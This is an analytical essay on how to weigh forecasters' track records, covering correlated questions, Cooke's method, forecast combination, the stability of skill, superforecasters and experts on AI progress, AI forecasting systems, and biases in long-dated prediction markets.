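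With only 40 independent questions, Ann would have the worse record about one time in five, and a pool that weights by track record would favour Cal. The significance test would detect Ann's advantage only 13% of the time. MacKay ran into this problem when the mathematics department at York held a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and attributed the win to luck. As a rule of thumb, MacKay would trust a winning margin of more than 0.02.

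A larger field makes the winner less trustworthy, because the luckiest of 300 people is luckier than the luckiest of three. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants on 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate few never won. Their forecasts were almost the same, so their scores were too. Contestants who were about 10 points off scored worse on average, but their scores varied more, and some of them had by chance erred towards the actual outcomes.

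The result depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous gave everyone errors of 15 to 45 points, the better contestants won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumed independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Still, a tournament that promotes its top 2% after one season will promote some lucky people along with the skilled ones.

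### One trend, many questions

The figure of 440 is based on treating questions as independent, but outcomes on AI questions are correlated. If AI progress speeds up, models pass more benchmark thresholds, more companies beat their revenue targets, and more people start using the products. A forecaster who expected fast progress will then look good on all of these questions at once.

Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and 66% of AI questions resolve yes in a fast year but only 34% in a slow one. Ann expects fast progress and forecasts 60% on every question. Cal expects slow progress and forecasts 40%. In a fast year, Ann's average Brier score is 0.228 and Cal's is 0.292. This gap is three times the advantage that took 440 questions to detect, and Ann will be ahead after 40 questions in nearly every fast year. In a slow year the scores are reversed, so neither is the better forecaster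 in the long run.

In this example any two questions from the same year have a correlation of about 0.1, which sounds negligible. But if every pair among n questions has correlation ρ, the average score is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. For 40 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is 40/4.9, or about 8. Adding more questions barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. If each year brought 40 such questions and the years were independent of one another, reaching 440 would take about 54 years.

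If the analyst treats the 40 questions as independent, the 5% test will wrongly find a difference between two equally good forecasters 38% of the time. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed for illustration. Metaculus proposed a larger discount for related questions in its bot tournament, which would count 40 of them as about five.

Expecting fast progress may reflect good judgement, but a year of AI questions mostly tests that belief once, however many questions there are. Several fast years in a row don't show whether a forecaster has good judgement either, because a person who reasons well about the trend and a person who always expects acceleration will both have done well. A tournament can get more independent evidence from the same number of questions by spreading them over different causes. Four unrelated groups of ten questions, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, are worth about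 21 independent questions, compared with about 8 if all forty were correlated at 0.1.

### Correcting Cooke's scores for related seeds

Related seed questions cause the same problem in Cooke's method, where they make calibrated experts look miscalibrated. In October 2026 Calleo proposed dividing the number of seeds by a "design effect", the factor by which shared surprises inflate the variation in the bin counts. If the design effect is 2, the ten seeds in the earlier example count as five. Ben's statistical accuracy then rises from 0.002 to 0.06 and Ann's from 0.83 to 0.93. Without a cut-off, Ben's share of the weight rises from 1.4% to 28%. Ben still looks overconfident, but five seeds are much weaker evidence of it than ten.

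To estimate the design effect, the analyst labels each seed by attributes such as quantity, region and period, assumes that seeds with more attributes in common move together more, and estimates from the data how strong the connection is. The calculation uses only the order in which the true answers fall within an expert's ranges, so an expert who always guesses too low is still penalized for it. Cooke's software already had a setting that reduced the effective number of seeds, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. Calleo shows that this setting is the same as the simplest version of the correction.

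In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seed questions, the uncorrected method gave 14% of calibrated experts a score below 0.05 when there were 10 seeds, and 68% when there were 100. The share rose because extra seeds added apparent evidence much faster than real evidence. A corrected score reduced both figures to 9%, still above the correct 5%.

Calleo also recalculated 45 published studies to see how much the correction could matter. With an assumed design effect of 2, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%. More than 5% of the total weight moved in 44% of the studies, but the expert with the most weight changed in only 9%. In three studies whose seeds had suitable labels, Calleo could estimate the design effect instead of assuming it. Their 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. One of these studies, on oil and economic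 growth, had given all the weight to one expert with a score of 0.011. The correction raised that score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. These estimates are rough, and depending on the assumptions, the oil study's 20 seeds could be equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 14 independent ones.

The correction makes the scores less biased, but in simulations it didn't improve the forecasts. Pools with corrected weights did about as well on new questions as pools with uncorrected weights, or slightly worse. The uncorrected method scored all the experts too harshly, but it penalized the weaker ones most.

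The cut-off mattered more. Without it, performance weights cut the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, they did little or no better than equal weights. Calleo also points out that if an analyst randomly splits related seeds into training and test sets, the same surprise affects both. Experts who happened to be right about that surprise then score well on both sets, which weakens the cross-validation evidence for performance weights. This problem would be severe for an AI panel whose seeds are all about last year's benchmarks, chips and revenue.

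### Why the plain average is hard to beat

Economists had the same problem when they combined forecasts of growth and inflation. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to calculate the weights that minimize a combined forecast's error. In practice those weights repeatedly produced less accurate forecasts than the plain average. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

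Most of the explanation fits in a small example. Ann and Ben forecast the same quantities, their errors are independent, and Ann's are typically 18% smaller. The best weight on Ann, w\*, is then 0.6. Using some other weight w adds

$$(w - w^*)^2 \times D$$

to the pool's average squared error, where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights have a bias, because 0.5 is always 0.1 away from the best weight. Weights estimated from the record have no such bias, but they are noisy. After ten questions, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so it is typically further from 0.6 than 0.5 is.

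An analyst can also compromise by starting at equal weights and going only a fraction λ of the way to the estimated ones. If the estimated weight has standard deviation s, the best fraction is

$$\lambda = \frac{(w^* - 0.5)^2}{(w^* - 0.5)^2 + s^2}$$

| Resolved questions | Added error, equal weights | Added error, estimated weights | Best λ | Added error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% of D | 2.3% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
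| 23 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.2% |

With the best λ, shrinking beats both equal weights and the estimated weights at every length of record, although after 100 questions it barely beats the estimated weights. The best λ depends on w\*, which nobody knows, but a rough guess will do, because any positive λ less than twice the best one still beats equal weights. If Ann and Ben are equally good, the best λ is zero, which gives equal weights.

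The estimated weights are less reliable than the table suggests because forecasters who rely on the same evidence make similar errors. If the correlation between Ann's and Ben's errors were 0.9, the estimated weight would be more than four times as noisy. Larger groups also make the weights less reliable because the analyst has more to estimate. A full calculation for 20 forecasters needs 20 variances and 190 correlations.

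Published explanations are consistent with this account. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's finding that the plain average can be more accurate when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating them adds error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, attributes the explanation based on bias and noise to Blanc and Setzer, and cites Elliott's result that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to offset the error from estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before a test can tell their forecasts apart.

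Better methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned how to combine two statistical models beat their plain average in only 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) reports more success with a form of shrinkage. Its method starts from weights based on past errors, then lowers the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the group's average. It beat the plain average and the methods that used only past errors in tests on professional forecasts of the US economy and on a competition to predict Walmart's sales. For Walmart, the weights came from 21 days of results and were tested on the next seven. An older method that estimated a separate correlation for every pair of forecasters did significantly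 worse than one that assumed a single correlation for all.

The second step of their method is risky for questions about AI, because the first person to notice that progress is accelerating will be far from the group's average. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may know something the others don't, and they use past performance partly to protect such people. That works only if the person's record is long enough to show skill.

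In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, track-record weights cut the error of the traders' pooled beliefs by 13%. That fits the formula for λ. Volunteers in a geopolitical tournament differ widely in skill, so the best weights are far from equal, and 113 questions on varied subjects give a fairly good idea of who is better.

### How stable is forecasting skill?

Weighting by track record also requires that people who forecast well one year forecast well the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected correlations from several tournaments, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, calculated new ones from the Good Judgment Project's data. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a later IARPA tournament.

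| Comparison | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, each forecaster's questions split at random into two halves | Atanasov and Himmelstein | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project polls, leaderboard rank in consecutive seasons | Atanasov and Himmelstein | 0.37, 0.44 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, volunteers | Atanasov and Himmelstein | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, paid online workers | Atanasov and Himmelstein | 0.54 |
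| Good Judgment Project, accuracy in consecutive seasons, adjusted for participation | Karvetski and colleagues | 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 |

The highest figure, 0.75, comes from halves of only about 21 questions each, which seems to contradict the calculation that skill takes hundreds of questions to detect. This is partly because telling careful volunteers from careless ones is much easier than telling Ann from Cal. The figure may also be high because a random split puts related questions in both halves, so one lucky belief raises a forecaster's score in both.

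The figures near 0.7 partly measure whether people keep taking part, because Karvetski and colleagues multiply each forecaster's score by the share of questions they answered. The leaderboard ranks probably understate skill, because some people lose interest between seasons. Someone who beat the field by one standard deviation should on average beat it by 0.4 standard deviations the next year if the true correlation is 0.4, and by 0.7 if it is 0.7.

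Superforecasters were more consistent than the year-to-year correlation among all forecasters would predict. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they didn't fall back towards the average in either of the two years after they earned the title. AI Impacts, citing a book by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next and that the correlation among all forecasters was 0.65. If scores followed a bell curve with that correlation, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there the next year. So either working in elite teams made the superforecasters better, or keeping the title was easier than winning it.

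Even stable skill only weakly predicts the accuracy of any one forecast, because one outcome is mostly luck. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Past accuracy was still useful for choosing whom to include in a pool. Among the first thirty people to forecast, the average forecast of the ten with the best previous records was more accurate than the average of all thirty. The median of all thirty was harder to improve on.

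When a forecaster has few resolved questions, the way they forecast can also help indicate skill. Forecasters who changed their minds in small steps tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model rate written explanations for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying, and the combined rating correlated with accuracy at 0.55. The ratings were more reliable for identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Both results come mainly from geopolitical questions, where situations usually change gradually. Small updates may work less well on AI questions, because one new model can settle several of them in a day.

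## Does a good record on other subjects carry over to AI?

Most superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, wars and treaties. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on a monthly survey about AI, calls them "historically accurate forecasters", a description based mostly on that record. Giving their AI forecasts extra weight assumes that their skill carries over. Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about AI, and enough of those questions have resolved to check the assumption.

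### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through 172 questions in four stages. The questions ranged from benchmark scores a few years ahead to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that would resolve too late to score against the outcome, the organizers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts.

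By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on them. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, with scores that would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

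Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that repeated the current value and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both formulas.

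On AI, though, the two groups were far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
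| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

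In both fields, then, the experts expected more progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did. That was the better guess for AI and the worse one for hydrogen, and the overall tie partly averages the two. A pool that weighted people by their overall XPT score would give the two groups the same influence on AI questions. A pool that kept a separate record for each subject would favour the experts on AI, but on the evidence of four questions. Few of those experts knew AI well, either. Between five and nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about AGI, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

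### Accurate forecasters had no particular view of extinction

The tournament's best-known disagreement was about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 6%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with an economist who helped run the tournament. Because the groups tied on the resolved questions, their records give no reason to prefer either number.

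The organizers also checked whether individuals' short-run accuracy was related to their forecasts of various risks by 2100. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This has a direct consequence for anyone pooling the forecasts. In a linear pool of n people whose weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

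$$\sum_i w_i p_i = \bar p + n\,\mathrm{cov}(w,p)$$

where p̄ is the plain average and the last term is the covariance between weights and forecasts. The pool moves away from the plain average only if people with larger weights tend to give different forecasts from the rest. If accuracy has no correlation with beliefs about extinction, weighting by accuracy gives roughly the same chance of extinction as equal weighting. Choosing which group to ask could change the answer sixfold.

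Accurate forecasters could still know more than others about long-run risk, despite the missing correlation. Short-run scores contain a lot of luck, which weakens their measured correlation with beliefs. If skill accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would show up as about 0.19, and one of 0.2 as about 0.13. With 169 people, only correlations above about 0.15 reach significance. The data therefore count against a strong link, but a weak one could easily have gone undetected.

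Many more XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% and the experts' was 9%. If he has not, both groups will score very well, with logarithmic losses of 0.01 and 0.09. If he has, their losses will be 4.6 and 2.4.

### Track-record weights on AI questions

The XPT compares groups of people, but Metaculus once compared two ways of pooling forecasts on its own AI questions. It scored the Community Prediction and the weighted and extremized Metaculus Prediction, which the site still published at the time, on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date.

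| Forecast (lower is better) | Yes-or-no questions, Brier score | Number and date questions, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a forecast of a number as many yes-or-no forecasts ("will it be below 10?", "below 11?") and averages their Brier scores.

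On the yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast was 12% more accurate, a much larger gain than the few thousandths of a Brier point it gained across the whole site. This is some of the best evidence that a general record helps on AI. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of extremizing, and it covers only 64 questions. If the gap between the two forecasts varied from question to question as much as the gap between Ann's and Cal's did, the 0.025 advantage would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

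On the number and date questions, the weighted forecast was 7% worse. One of the study's authors explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that extremizing increased the overconfidence. That is a reason not to extremize on AI, but it isn't evidence against the weights.

AI questions also looked harder than others. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports an average log score of 0.701 on the questions in a Metaculus contest with cash prizes, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's resolved questions about numbers and dates (higher is better). Forecasters' errors in that contest already differed by area of AI, as they underestimated progress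 on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because they all answer the same questions, it is the best continuing record of how these groups' views on AI differ.

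In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This meant solving five of only 15 problems. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions in that wave, and where they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress.

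The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked about the longest software tasks that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

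The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, defined as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

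Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

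The errors were large, even in Todd's own forecasts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Todd expected the best score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

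The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

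Todd's exercise is a review rather than a tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to check and didn't calculate a proper score for each group. Many of the forecasts are medians, which show how far a group was from the outcome but not how unlikely the group thought that outcome was. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion favours Todd's earlier view. In the review's favour, Todd reports misses in both directions and notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

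### Forecasters who were about right, or too fast

A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 gave a much better result. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

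| Question (end of 2025) | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
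| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with errors in both directions. Forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks, underestimating revenue by nearly half and expecting about three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was several months out of date. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, and Epoch AI estimates that the usual assumption of two- to threefold growth would have fallen well short even from the correct figure.

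Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected of a calibrated group. On revenue, only 58% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in forecasting the benchmarks. The second group was slightly ahead, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. This supports the XPT result with a different group and a different long-run question. A year of checkable forecasts gave no reason to favour either side of the argument about timelines. Accuracy depended more on when a forecast was made. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored far higher than earlier models, and about 10% too high afterwards.

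Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than humans within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how quickly each measure moved with the pace their scenario had predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step the scenario puts a year away would take about 18 months. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%.

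The errors again depended on the subject. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than predicted, while its revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By September 2026, even this aggressive scenario was too low on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The comparison is a little harsh, because the scenario describes the outcome its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median date.

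Public figures have also been wrong by expecting too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five have settled and one came true. The four that failed include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the XPT superforecasters had thought almost impossible. An anonymous site's list of the loudest predictions is weak evidence about careful forecasters, but it shows that giving the most weight to whoever expects the fastest progress would have done badly too.

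### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters offer another test of whether skill carries over. They now have good records on general questions, and they were trained on far more text about AI than any human forecaster has read.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from regularly published figures such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best was from a company called Cassi AI. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, a first for any AI system. The institute had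 earlier projected parity "in around a year" by extending a straight line, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Superforecasters had doubts about this race. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI".

The claim of parity has weaknesses, and the institute points out some of them. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, even though the Good Judgment Project had found that both teamwork and updating improve accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but these objections are fair.

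Copying is a more serious problem for using the results as a track record. The systems could see the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices they saw. Of these, 437 did significantly worse than the price. A good score on questions that already have a well-informed price shows little about how a forecaster would do on an AI question without one.

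Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments are a cleaner test because the bots can't see the human forecasts. Ten Pro Forecasters compete with a team of the ten best bots. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20 points behind, which means the Pros typically gave the right answer about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did. The gap was 1.25 points on 99 questions in spring 2026 (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and 0.26 points by summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four Pros still beat every individual bot.

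Weighting by track record also had a clear success in these tournaments. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by their scores on a separate set of questions that the Pros don't answer. In the summer tournament, that team finished 0.26 points behind the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots, weighted equally, finished 12 points behind. Selecting by record probably worked so well because many of the 274 bots were poor forecasters and because the selection and test questions came from the same mix of subjects.

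Forecasting skill can weaken when the kind of question changes. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes this result and then names AI progress as the subject on which the usual techniques seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, the best human forecasters and the AI systems that match them on other subjects made the same mistake about AI. Both gave only a 5% chance that it would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

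### Bad habits, missing knowledge or one surprise?

One explanation is that superforecasters learned habits that suit slow-moving politics. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is usually sound. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved no, so a forecaster who knew only that and always said 33% would score 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. If AI systems learned this habit from human experts, through prompts or forecasting advice in their training data, that would explain why both kinds of forecaster made the same error. The explanation also fits the climate results, where caution made the superforecasters less wrong than the experts.

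For AI, however, the status quo is a steep trend, so the habit gives different answers depending on what a forecaster assumes will stay the same. Todd notes that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as one rising from 10% to 20%, because progress tends to be steady in odds, or something close to odds, rather than in percentage points. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% when the AI Digest survey opened to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another year like that would take it to 96%, and it had reached 94% by September 2026. But measured from o3's 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025, and another doubling would give about 60%. Continuing the trend is better than assuming no change, but the forecast still depends on where the forecaster decides the trend begins.

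A second explanation is that superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. The experts' 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7% in the XPT supports this, as does the good performance of the AI Digest's respondents on benchmarks. But knowledge of the field doesn't seem to be enough, since the AI researchers who said 2054 for a famous mathematics problem were experts, and so were the LEAP panellists who expected 14% on a programming benchmark that stood at 33% within weeks. Knowledge may also be hard to separate from enthusiasm, because people who expect a technology to matter are more likely to make a career of it. The experts were over-optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that some of their advantage on AI came from enthusiasm.

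The third explanation is that AI moved fast, everyone was surprised, and the size of each person's error mainly reflects what they had believed beforehand. Some experts whom Alexander consulted don't accept that there is an anomaly to explain. The weight the experts should get from the XPT depends on whether its four AI results were separate surprises. The experts' probabilities for those results were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the ratios to give 65 to 1, and a pool that started with equal weights for the two groups would give the experts 98%. If the results were one surprise seen four times, they would count as a single ratio of about 2.8 to 1, and the experts would get 74%. The truth is probably closer to 74%, because three of the four results measure what language models can do with text.

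The shared surprise can't fully explain the errors, because they didn't all go the same way. The same forecasters who underestimated revenue overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the Metaculus contestants who underestimated progress on benchmarks overestimated growth in computing power. Forecasters also kept underestimating mathematics and revenue after seeing several years of results. Todd says that in early 2025 he hedged between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this at the end of that year. Since he could learn from the error, it was a mistake and not just bad luck.

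Superforecasters seem to be learning too. LEAP asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose 0.39 points and the experts' rose 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. An analyst who raised all of the superforecasters' AI forecasts because they were too low in 2022 would be correcting an error that the superforecasters may already have corrected.

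## What happens to staked money when an AI question pays out late or never?

People who run prediction markets don't have to decide whether a superforecaster's record carries over to AI, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it. But the exchange holds the bettor's money until the question resolves, which may take ten years or more for a question about AGI.

### A wrong price that nobody corrects

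Suppose every trader gives an event a 60% chance, the contract pays out in ten years, and a government bond pays 4% a year. A dollar in the bond grows to 1.04¹⁰ = $1.48. A YES contract will be worth 60 cents on average, so a trader who could buy the bond instead will pay at most 0.60/1.48 = 41 cents for it. A NO contract will be worth 40 cents on average, so a trader will pay at most 27 cents, and NO costs that little only when YES costs 73 cents or more. At any YES price between 41 and 73 cents, nobody wants to bet either way. If the last trade was at 45 cents or at 70, the price would stay there even though every trader believes 60%.

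The gap exists because the two sides of a bet have to put up a dollar between them, and here they would put up only 68 cents, which is 32 cents short. The size of the gap depends on the interest rate and the wait, not on the probability. The gap is about 4 cents for a one-year contract and about 18 cents for a five-year contract.

Traders who disagree with the price may still trade, but mostly to buy the cheaper contract. If a ten-year YES contract is priced at 10 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 15% expects a 50% gain from buying it, slightly better than the bond's 48%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% has to pay 90 cents for a NO contract worth 95 cents on average, a gain of under 6% in ten years. The first trader buys, the second stays out, and the price ends up too high. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca,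 2026), the economist Werner Antweiler worked out this asymmetry in 2012 and showed that it pulls the prices of long-dated contracts towards 50 cents. A year later, Page and Clemen found the same bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early exchange. Prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 5 to 11 points when the contract had more than 100 days to run.

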